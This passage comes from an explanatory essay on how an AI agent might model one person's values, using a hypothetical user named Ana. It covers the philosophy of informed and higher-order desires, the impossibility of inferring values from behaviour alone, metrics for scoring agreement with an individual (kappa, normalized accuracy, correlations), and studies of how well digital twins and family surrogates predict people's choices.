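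Both objections are to the idea of full information. Norlin points out that one could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and he suspects Rosati might accept that. Even more modestly, an agent can give Ana the main facts that bear on a decision, let her think, and ask again. This would have worked for Lonnie, who wanted to feel better and was only mistaken about the drink, and it would probably work for the share fund. It would help much less with the ventilator, because there Ana needs to know what it would be like to live a life she has never lived.

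*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) imagines a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the information permits but does not require. The informed self wants the ordinary self to convert too, but the ordinary self has no good reason to listen. The informed self therefore needs a standard for deciding which of his wishes to pass on. That standard can't be what is good for the ordinary self, because the full-information account is supposed to define that. Any model of an informed Ana needs such a standard too. If a language model predicts what she would want without one, its training will supply some view of what informed people want.

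### What she wants to want

Ana wants to sell when the market falls, but she may also want not to act on that desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which of one's desires to act on. He thought that such volitions were essential to being a person, and called a creature without them a wanton. A wanton "does not care about his will", as quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes. Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. An agent that copied this man's behavior would buy him the drug, while one that followed his second-order volition would help him stay away from it.

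Ordinary records contain little evidence about second-order volitions. The best evidence is probably the precautions a person takes against her own impulses. If Ana deletes the trading app from her phone, or tells the agent to wait a week before acting on any order to sell, she has indicated which of her wishes she wants to act on.

But people sometimes disown desires that are central to their lives. Suppose Ana, at the end of a tiring winter, tells a friend she wishes she cared less about Marko's troubles. An agent that always deferred to second-order volitions might start reducing his reserve. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, suggests that desires may be truly part of us because of their role in our lives or because of how they relate to our other desires. Ana has arranged her money and her Saturdays around Marko for years, which is better evidence of what she cares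 about than one remark.

### Why behavior cannot separate a value from a mistake

Ana's two share sales fit more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system could not work out from her behavior alone which of her choices were errors, however long it watched her.

They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns those values into behavior, including all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, the complete pattern of what she does in every situation:

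p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π, and has to work out both p and R from it.

Ana's spending is a small example. After her bills and Marko's rent, she has 400 euros left each month. For two years she has spent it within days on taxis, restaurants and weekends in good hotels, and has added nothing to her savings. Perhaps she values comfort. Or perhaps she values saving but lacks self-control, so that anything she can enjoy only later counts for half as much when she decides. With invented numbers for the rewards, the two models look like this:

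| Model | Reward for comforts | Reward for saving | Planner | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values comfort | 10 | 6 | picks the larger number | spends (10 against 6) |
| Values saving, lacks self-control | 6 | 10 | halves whatever comes later, then picks the larger | spends (6 against 5) |

Both models fit all 24 months perfectly. Now the bank offers Ana an account that takes the 400 euros on payday and locks it away until she retires. She has authorized the agent to accept or refuse such offers. If she values comfort, the account reduces her reward by 4 units every month, and the agent should refuse. If she values saving, it increases her reward by 4 units every month, and the agent should accept. The agent can't determine from the 24 months which action is right, and a wrong guess harms her either way.

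Many learning systems avoid the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. The usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is its expected value to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. This formula treats mistakes as random. If saving were worth more to Ana, she would choose comforts at most half the time, and the chance of her doing so 24 months in a row would be less than one in 16 million. The system would therefore infer with great confidence that she values comfort more. But a lack of self-control pushes her the same way every month, so more data would only make the system more confident in a conclusion that may be wrong.

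Without an assumption of this kind, Ana's behavior cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward. Ana's behavior is therefore consistent with her valuing only stamp collecting and being hopeless at pursuing it. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her policy completely. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a result about the agent's regret, which is the gap between what it achieves for Ana and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behavior.

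Scientists usually deal with rival explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. The paper's main contribution is to argue that this fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and they find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- Ana values nothing, and her planner just does what she does.
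- Ana values exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner is perfect.
- Ana disvalues exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Anyone who has a program for Ana's behavior can write these pairs with a few extra lines. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a sensible account of her needs much more, such as how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. They prove that for any sensible pair there is another of about the same length with all the signs reversed, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and acts against it. We therefore can't use simplicity to choose between the two.

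Experiments can help if we assume something about the planner. Suppose the bank lets Ana decide now about an account that starts next month. The comforts and savings are both in the future, so a planner that lacks self-control halves both, and she accepts (5 against 3). If she values comfort, she refuses. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues for such tests in general, because a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another where the payoffs have a different scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices. But the proof requires knowing how her choices depend on her rewards. Without that knowledge, if Ana accepts the account, she may value saving, or she may love comfort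 and agree to whatever the bank suggests.

People judge each other's values and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, which is to treat people's apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and to give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. On that assumption, the evening Ana spent working out Marko's 130,000 euros counts for more than 24 quick decisions on payday. The assumption seems reasonable, but somebody still has to choose it, and Ana is the obvious person to approve it.

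### Whether to copy mistakes

Suppose the agent does manage to identify Ana's errors. It is not obvious that it should leave them out.

The best argument for copying a person's apparent errors is that people disagree about what an error is. Many people prefer a certain 30 euros to an 80% chance of 40. When both chances are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of 40 euros to a 25% chance of 30. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, this switch is irrational. Three-quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants made at least one reversal of this general type, and those who made more were harder for the agents to predict. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are difficult to put into words. Armstrong and Mindermann report that when psychologists in the 1970s asked people about a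 related puzzle, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that "corrected" such choices would replace Ana's attitude to risk with somebody else's theory. She is also entitled to waste her own money, and she may feel that an agent that never does so is unlike her.

But Ana doesn't want her agent to forget appointments just because she does. Many of her mistakes come from tiredness or fear, which the agent doesn't have, and she would correct them herself if she noticed. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should capture the rules a person has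 considered well and the ways she simplifies hard decisions, but leave out random variation in how she applies them. If Ana means to pay Marko's rent on the first of the month and once paid it on the ninth, the agent should pay on the first.

That works for slips, which Ana herself would call mistakes. It doesn't settle whether the agent should copy her two panic sales, because she might defend them. Since she bears most of the cost, the sensible course is to describe the pattern to her on a calm day and let her decide whether the agent should repeat it.

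Prejudice is different because it harms other people. Ana is hiring a carer to visit Marko. She says she goes only by references, but in five earlier rounds of hiring she never called back an applicant with a foreign surname. An agent that learned from her record would reject such applicants faster and more consistently than she does. Full information would not necessarily remove her prejudice. Railton accepts that some people may have an objective interest in things that others find repulsive, and he prefers to condemn such interests as immoral rather than deny that they are part of the person's good. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let AI systems adapt to people's differing values only once those standards are met. The proposal is mainly about the values of whole societies,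 but it suits this case well, because it may be unlawful for Ana to reject applicants for their surnames, and if so, she should not be able to have an agent do it for her.

There is still a reason to keep Ana's flaws in the model. If her sister asks whether Ana would have hired a certain applicant, the accurate answer may be no because of a prejudice, and an agent that said yes would misreport her. The agent can predict a prejudiced choice without making it. If a builder removes Ana's errors from the model, or uses a language model that corrects them without being instructed to, the agent can't warn her about them.

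### Preferences built from values and roles

All the candidates so far are kinds of preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong place to start, because people construct them from values and reasons. Their model of a decision has three steps. Ana first evaluates her options separately under each value that applies, such as kindness or cost. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation. Finally, she acts on the resulting order of preference.

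If Ana has turned down her last six Saturday invitations, a model of her choices will predict that she will decline the farewell dinner too. But she turned them down because of Marko, and if he is away that weekend, she may be glad to go. An agent that knew her reason could work this out, while one that had only learned the ranking "Saturday at home over Saturday out" would decline for her.

The weighing step can also fail. Ana may find loyalty to an old colleague and a promise to her brother so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. A single numerical score can't represent this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An agent that relied on such a score would favor one even though Ana did not.

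People have different aims in different roles. Ana may be strict about spending as a council employee and generous as a sister, so a model that learned from her office decisions would predict her choices at home poorly. The agent also has a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a general-purpose assistant should be guided by the ideal of a good assistant rather than by its user's preferences, which may be incomplete or may change. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, does not pretend to know which option is better when the choice is hard, puts the user's deeper values ahead of some immediate requests, and refuses to harm others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same critique and traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics.

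Defenders of preference-based methods can reasonably reply that they can include Marko's plans among the facts about each option, so that a model of Ana's choices can learn that she goes out when he is away. They can also correct for ignorance, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and economists are justified in relying on theories that do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The agent also has to learn Ana's values somehow. If she describes them, it has to rely on her statements, and Ellis and Huang's participants were not very good at describing what they wanted.

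The ideal of a good assistant is also not Ana's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to decide collectively what it includes, which makes sense for a product that millions of people use. But it means that other people's judgment shapes an agent that is supposed to be faithful to her. The ideal also mostly concerns how to treat her. It might require the agent to be careful with her savings, but the agent would still need to learn from her how much Marko's rent matters.

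The preference-based side seems to have the stronger argument about Ana's mail and travel. There are hundreds of similar decisions, Ana can correct the bad ones, and anyone can check a predicted choice against what she does. Its argument is much weaker for the ventilator, because Ana has never made a choice like it and the agent can only reason from what she cares about and why.

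## How to score agreement with one person

Suppose the agent predicts how Ana will answer 100 requests and gets 90 right. It may know her well, or she may turn down nine requests in ten and the agent may predict a refusal every time. We can't tell which without knowing what a predictor with less information would have scored. It also helps to know how often Ana would give the same answers if asked twice.

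### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the agent and the person give the same answer:

A = matches / questions.

Ana has good reason to care about this number, because every mismatch is an answer she would not have given. But it counts all mismatches equally, whether the agent misjudged a parking permit or a transfer out of Marko's reserve. It can also hide complete failure on the rarer answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a way to score each answer separately:

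agreement on yes = 2 × (times both say yes) / (her yeses + the agent's yeses).

If Ana refuses 90 requests and the agent predicts 100 refusals, it scores 95% on "no" and 0% on "yes".

When the answers are ratings, researchers often give partial credit for near misses. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), for instance, scores ratings from 1 to 5 as 1 minus the average error divided by 4. This makes scores look high, since a twin that answered 3 to everything could never score below 50%.

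### Agreement above a baseline

A baseline is the score of a predictor that uses no information about the individual, such as one that always gives the most common answer. Suppose Ana would refuse 90 of her 100 requests, but most people would accept each one. A predictor that gave most people's answer would match her only 10 times, so the agent's score of 90 would show that it had learned something about her. But a rule of always refusing would also score 90, and it uses only the fact that Ana usually refuses. A builder should compare the agent with both predictors. The first comparison shows whether the agent has learned anything about her, and the second shows whether it can pick out the requests she would accept.

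Subtracting the baseline from the agent's score can mislead when comparing results with different baselines. An agent that scores two points above a 97% baseline avoids two-thirds of the baseline's errors, while an agent that scores two points above a 50% baseline avoids only one in 25.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa divides the gain by the room for improvement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random while keeping their own proportions of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

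A study of consent to stroke treatment shows how far kappa and raw agreement can diverge. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and a relative or friend of each. The patients said what they would want in four imagined strokes. Their surrogates then answered the same questions without having heard the patients' answers. The first choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment:

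| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chooses the drug | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refuses it | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 192 cases out of 200, so pₒ is 0.96. Since 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug,

pₑ = 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.9513,

κ = (0.96 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513) = 0.18.

Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreements. These 200 pairs had 8 disagreements, 18% fewer than the 9.75 expected by chance alone.

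Nearly every patient wanted the drug, so a surrogate who simply chose it would usually be right. Five patients refused it, and the surrogates identified one of them. If that one surrogate had chosen the drug instead, agreement would have fallen slightly, to 95.5%, and kappa would have dropped to −0.02. Because this kappa depends so heavily on one pair, it is weak evidence about surrogates in general.

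The other three decisions allow a comparison with the simplest baseline, calculated here from the counts that Bryant and colleagues published:

| Choice | Agreement | Always giving the patients' commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a trial with fixed 50:50 allocation | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
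| Drug or a trial that shifts patients toward the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The surrogates did worse than the baseline every time. The comparison is a little unfair in the last row, because nobody could have known beforehand which answer would be more common, but a stranger could probably have guessed it in the first two rows. The surrogates were also fairly sure they were right. Their certainty that the patient had made the same choice averaged 8.4 out of 10 for the first decision and 7.5 for the last, where they did no better than chance.

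Bryant and colleagues think kappa makes the surrogates look worse than they were, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96 for the first decision. The two statistics differ in what they count as chance. Because nearly everyone chose the drug, kappa puts chance agreement at 95%, while AC1 puts it at about 5%. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* gives a reasonable argument for AC1, which is that raters may mostly give one answer because they correctly recognize that it is usually right, and kappa gives them no credit for this expertise.

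The 96% figure is useful to a doctor who needs to know how often a surrogate's consent matches the patient's wishes. But AC1 is the wrong statistic for judging whether the surrogates knew anything particular about their own patients, because a rule of always choosing the drug would get an AC1 of 0.97, higher than the surrogates' score. Kappa is closer to the right one, since the same rule would get a kappa of 0.

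Kappa also means something different when there is only one principal. Bryant and colleagues calculated it over 200 patients answering one question. If we calculated it over Ana's 100 requests, kappa would correct for how often she says yes, so an agent would get no credit for knowing that she usually refuses.

### Normalized accuracy

None of these measures accounts for people contradicting themselves. If Ana gives the same answer only 80% of the time when asked again two weeks later, it seems harsh to mark an agent down for every mismatch. Normalized accuracy divides the agent's score by the person's self-consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, where they simulate people they had interviewed.

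Say a proxy matches Ana on 72% of questions, the commonest answer matches her on 65%, and her self-consistency is 80%:

- The proxy's normalized accuracy is 72 / 80 = 90%.
- The baseline's normalized accuracy is 65 / 80 = 81%.
- The proxy closes (72 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 47% of the gap between the baseline and Ana's self-consistency.

The 47% is a better guide than the 90% to what the proxy has learned about Ana, because a predictor with no information about her already agrees with her about 80% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise the 90%, but most buyers would take it to mean that the proxy was nearly a copy of her.

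This happened with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions each. Its makers built a digital twin of every participant. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed the makers' scoring. The twins scored 72.65% and the participants' agreement with themselves scored 81.63%, which gives a normalized accuracy of 89%. Predicting each answer from the average of other participants' answers scored 75.56%, or 92.6% normalized. The twins therefore closed −48% of the gap between the average's score and the participants' agreement with themselves, meaning they were further from the participants than the average was. The choice of score also explains how the makers could report good results while *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested the same twins on new questions, warned of an "illusion of personalization".

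Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose Ana has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it 88.7% of the time, independently each time she is asked. Two of her answers to the same question then agree about 80% of the time, because both are usual or both are unusual (0.887² + 0.113²). An agent that always gave her usual answer would match her 88.7% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 111% (88.7 / 80). So an agent that scores 100% matches Ana as often as she matches herself, but it can still have considerable room to improve.

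The ratio also inflates the scores of agents whose principals are inconsistent. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would have a self-consistency of 50%, and an agent that tossed its own coin would score 100%. Park and colleagues now report both raw accuracy and self-consistency together in their main text, which they consider clearer. Adding the baseline as a third number lets readers calculate any of the ratios.

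### Scoring a probability

An agent can also attach a probability to its prediction, and counting matches ignores this. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the agent gave that Ana would say yes, and y is 1 if she said yes and 0 if she said no. A lower score is better. If Ana says no, an agent that was 99% sure of a yes scores 0.98 for that prediction, while one that was 55% sure scores 0.30.

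To compare this with a baseline, one calculates a skill score:

skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

If 65% of people say yes, a baseline that gives every yes a probability of 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. An agent that scores 0.18 on the same people has a skill of 21%. An agent that can hand a decision back to Ana needs accurate probabilities to identify which of its guesses are uncertain. But an agent with a good average score can still make a few confident mistakes about the decisions she cares about most.

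### Correlation across questions and across people

For ratings and amounts of money, researchers often report a correlation. The usual one, Pearson's, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where the x are real answers, the y are predictions, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It runs from −1 to 1. The result depends greatly on what one sums over. In the example below, Ana, her sister and Marko have rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to do three things, and each has a twin whose prediction is in brackets.

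| | Ana | Her sister | Marko | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend a relative money | 9 (7) | 7 (9) | 8 (8) | 8 |
| Keep savings in shares | 3 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 (4) | 4 |
| Give a speech | 1 (3) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 2 |

The correlation across questions, down each person's column, is 0.96 for Ana, 0.96 for her sister and 1 for Marko. But the correlation across people is −1 in every row, because the model has swapped the two sisters. The correlation across questions stays high because both sisters, like most people, would rather lend money than give a speech.

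A swap of this kind also leaves every average unchanged. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* about research that uses twins in place of participants. Randomly assigning a set of predicted answers to the wrong people would not change the overall distribution or the measured effect of an experiment. That may not matter to somebody studying the population, but it would be disastrous for Ana, who would be given someone else's predicted answers.

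Psychologists who study how well people judge each other's personalities faced this problem long before digital twins existed. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls the correlation across people "trait accuracy" and the correlation across traits within one person "profile accuracy". *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that a judge can get good profile accuracy just by knowing what people are usually like. Researchers therefore separate this "normative" part from the "distinctive" part that concerns the individual.

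Correlation across people avoids this problem but has its own weaknesses. If the twins rated everyone's willingness to hold shares two points too low, the correlation would still be 1, and an agent that acted on the ratings might sell shares its principal wanted to keep. When a model predicts the same answer for everybody, the correlation is undefined, and leaving out such questions inflates the model's average score. Noise in people's answers also lowers correlations. The standard correction divides r by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the predictions and one for the human answers, where reliability is the correlation between repeated answers. With perfectly repeatable predictions, an r of 0.40 against human answers with a reliability of 0.64 becomes 0.50. The corrected figure estimates how well the model tracks people's settled views, but an agent has to work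 with the answers people actually give.

Someone testing an agent for Ana alone has only one column of the table. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the average answer to each question before correlating. Ana's answers become +1, −1 and −1, the twin's predictions become −1, +1 and +1, and the correlation is −1, which reveals the swap. Calculating the averages requires other people's answers to the same questions. These are easy to find for opinions about taxes but hard for whether to skip a Saturday with Marko.

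### The average answer and the individual deviation

Ahn and colleagues apply this subtraction to digital twins in general. They convert answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and divide each one into parts:

answer = item mean + individual deviation,

individual deviation = stable signal + noise.

The item mean is the average human answer to the question, and the noise is the part of a person's answer that changes when they answer again. Suppose people on average answer 50 to a question about keeping savings in cash, and Ana answers 80, so her individual deviation is +30. If her answers would average 74 over many askings, then 24 points of the deviation are stable and 6 are noise.

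Two rounds of answers from a large group are enough to estimate the proportions, without asking Ana the same question that many times. If the noise in the two rounds is unrelated, the correlation between people's deviations in one round and the next equals the stable share of the variance. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered 49 suitable questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The stable share was 61.2%, and the other 38.8% was noise. A predictor that gave the stable part of everyone's deviations exactly would have a squared correlation of 61.2% with the deviations, and no predictor could do better.

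The twins came nowhere near that. Ahn and colleagues scored predictions in four public datasets:

| Dataset | Twins' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Squared correlation with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210 (210 social science experiments) | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |
| Megastudy (new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants) | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES (a survey of American voters in 2016) | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |

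The datasets define accuracy differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The item mean had the highest accuracy in every row. The twins' correlations are small but not just luck, so their predictions do contain a little information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues gave each Megastudy participant somebody else's predictions, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% for the participants' own twins.

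The item mean is a baseline for how high a predictor can score without knowing anything about the individual. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the item mean is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which the language model was not given. The comparison would be unfair if the item mean were meant as a rival product.

Ahn and colleagues also divide the stable signal into two parts. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The remaining 54.8 points are specific to the question, like Ana's unusual attachment to a cash reserve. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, less than 100% because those answers contain noise too. So most of what the model missed could be predicted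 from a person's earlier answers to the same questions.

How much the model recovered depended on the topic. On ten questions about participants' support for various policies, it recovered 13.4 points of question-specific signal. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's deviations on them were nearly as stable. The model worked from a persona, a description of the participant compiled from earlier surveys. The personas may have contained little relevant to those 29 questions, and the model may also have used them badly. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, got a squared correlation of 15.4% from the same survey records, but it also learned from other participants' answers.

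In the Megastudy, giving the model more information raised the squared correlation from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise it further.

Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the question-specific signal that models recovered in the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after. The signal fell from 4.3 points to 1.7 in the Megastudy and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. Meanwhile, the spread of the Megastudy predictions grew from 63% of the human spread to 93%. The tuned twins differed from one another about as much as real people do, but in the wrong ways, so a builder who looked only at the variety of their answers would have thought the tuning had worked. In SocSci210, one tuned model had a squared correlation of 7.6% on the studies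 it had trained on and 0.7% on new ones, so a builder also has to test on questions left out of the training.

These results cover a narrow range of tasks. Ahn and colleagues kept only survey questions with ordered answers, such as ratings, and just four of them in ANES. Most of the models are old, because they scored predictions that earlier studies had released for three of the datasets and ran a model that its makers had released for SocSci210. The ANES predictions, for example, come from GPT-3. Later simulations can do better. Park and colleagues, using Claude Opus 5.5 and two-hour interviews, predicted answers to survey questions more accurately than guessing the most common answer. The 61.2% estimate also comes from one set of questions over about four weeks, and the stable share could be quite different for decisions about money or medical care.

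Any agent for Ana should still beat the average answer. For decisions that recur, such as invitations and parking permits, it can look up what she said last time, which in Twin-2K-500 worked far better than inferring her answer from a persona. For the ventilator, it will have an earlier answer to look up only if somebody asks her while she is well.

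## How well relatives and algorithms predict a patient's choice

Unless someone asks Ana while she is well whether she would want a ventilator, whoever decides for her will have to predict her answer. Her sister is the obvious person to ask. Researchers have tested how well relatives make such predictions for decades, and have more recently tested algorithms. Relatives are right about two times in three, but a stranger who knew only what most people want would often do as well.

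### How often relatives are right

Surrogates correctly predicted 68% of patients' treatment choices in the systematic review usually cited on this question. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes the results, which cover 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations where they could no longer decide, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies used 151 situations and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than nine in ten situations involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive. In one, patients imagined being in a coma on a breathing machine after a major stroke, probably never to wake, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Several studies found that doctors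 predicted patients' choices less accurately than surrogates did.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) also reviewed later work and found a median accuracy of 71%. The middle half of the results ranged from 64% to 75%, but a few were far outside that range, partly because the studies asked for different predictions. Guessing whether someone would accept a treatment is easier than guessing how important she would say it is not to be a burden.

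Relatives clearly do better than a coin toss, but, like the surrogates in the stroke-consent study, they look much weaker when compared with always guessing the most common answer. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. One question was whether they would forgo all life-prolonging treatment if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to make decisions, with little hope of recovering that ability. Of the respondents, 94.6% said they would. When asked for their partner's answer, 81.3% reported it correctly, 8.4% got it wrong, and about 10% said they had no idea. Guessing "forgo it" for every partner would have been right about 95% of the time.

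About 36% of these people said they knew their partner's preferences for medical treatment very well, and 46% said rather well. Those who said "very well" got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they did not know. But many of the confident people were still wrong, and Meier and colleagues point out that people who feel sure see little reason to ask.

### Naming a surrogate and telling her what you want

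Formally appointing her sister, or telling her sister what she wants, might not make the sister's predictions about Ana more accurate. Neither helped in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those whom state law would have designated by kinship, and most people presumably choose the husband or daughter whom the law would have designated anyway.

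Discussing treatment seems more likely to make a difference, and some studies in Clayton and colleagues' review found that it did. In 1994, Sulmasy tested 50 pairs and found that those who had talked about the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. In a second study, of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken in detail about care at the end of life. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean being right about 74% of the time. In 1997, Matheis-Kraft had some surrogates listen while the patient discussed her values with a researcher, and those surrogates predicted better than the ones who had not listened.

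In the largest studies, however, discussion did not improve surrogates' accuracy. Moorman analyzed 2,750 pairs and found that discussion made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure, but no less likely to be wrong. A second analysis a year later also found no gain in accuracy.

These results may not conflict. A "discussion" can be a remark on the way home from a funeral or an hour spent going through particular treatments, and Sulmasy's larger study asked about detailed conversations. Families who have those conversations may also understand each other better in other ways, so the conversations themselves may explain only part of the difference. Read cautiously, the results suggest that vague conversations make surrogates more confident but not more accurate, and that detailed ones probably help somewhat. If Ana wants her sister to know her wishes about the ventilator, she should discuss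 it with her specifically.

### Guessing from one's own preference

Relatives may mispredict a patient's choice through projection, or predicting someone else's choice from one's own preference. Ana's sister might imagine being on a ventilator, find the idea unbearable, and conclude that Ana would refuse one.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, studied 153 British adults who had partners. The participants imagined a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that would take weeks or months. Without the treatment, the patient would die. If it worked, she would return to her current health, and if it failed, she would survive either bedbound or unaware of her surroundings. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment.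 The point where they switched from yes to no measured how much risk they would take. They did the task three times, once choosing for themselves, once choosing for their partner, and once predicting what their partner would choose.

On average, the predictions for partners were within two percentage points of the participants' own choices, a difference small enough to be chance. This is only weak evidence of projection, because the participants and their partners were similar sorts of people, and even perfect predictions would have had about the same average. To tell projection from accuracy, the researchers would have had to ask the partners for their own choices, then check whether each participant's errors leaned toward his or her own preference.

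More direct evidence comes from *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), in which the same researchers interviewed 12 older couples about how they had decided for each other. When people were unsure what their partner wanted, some chose what they would want for themselves. Meier and colleagues also report that earlier studies found surrogates frequently projected their own preferences onto patients.

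Projection does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. If a share p of people want a treatment, and a couple's preferences are unrelated, then someone who reports their own preference as their partner's will be right with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

When p is 90%, projection predicts the patient's choice correctly 82% of the time. When p is 60%, it is right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Always giving the most common answer would be more accurate, at 90% and 60% respectively. Real couples tend to have more in common than this formula assumes, so projection should do somewhat better in practice.

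For the Swiss question about life-prolonging treatment, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90% if everyone had reported their own preference as their partner's. Excluding those who said they had no idea, respondents were right 91% of the time. This does not prove that they were projecting, but on that question their knowledge of their partners made them barely more accurate than projection would have.

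### Choosing more treatment for others

A surrogate can also predict the patient's wish correctly and then choose something else. In the 2019 experiment, people accepted treatment for their partner at chances of success about seven points lower than they would have accepted for themselves, and about five points lower than they predicted their partner would accept. They were therefore choosing more treatment for their partner than they thought the partner would have chosen.

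The 12 older couples did the same. After excluding one couple with unusual preferences, Batteux and colleagues found that people accepted treatment for their partner at chances about nine points lower than for themselves. In the interviews, almost all said they intended to follow their partner's wishes, but they also wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. In earlier research, relatives who had made such decisions in real life described a responsibility to preserve life and found it hard to set aside their own wish not to lose the patient.

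Talking beforehand did not remove this tendency. In the 2019 experiment, participants who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this way were more confident in their decisions. But their decisions were no closer to what they predicted the partner wanted.

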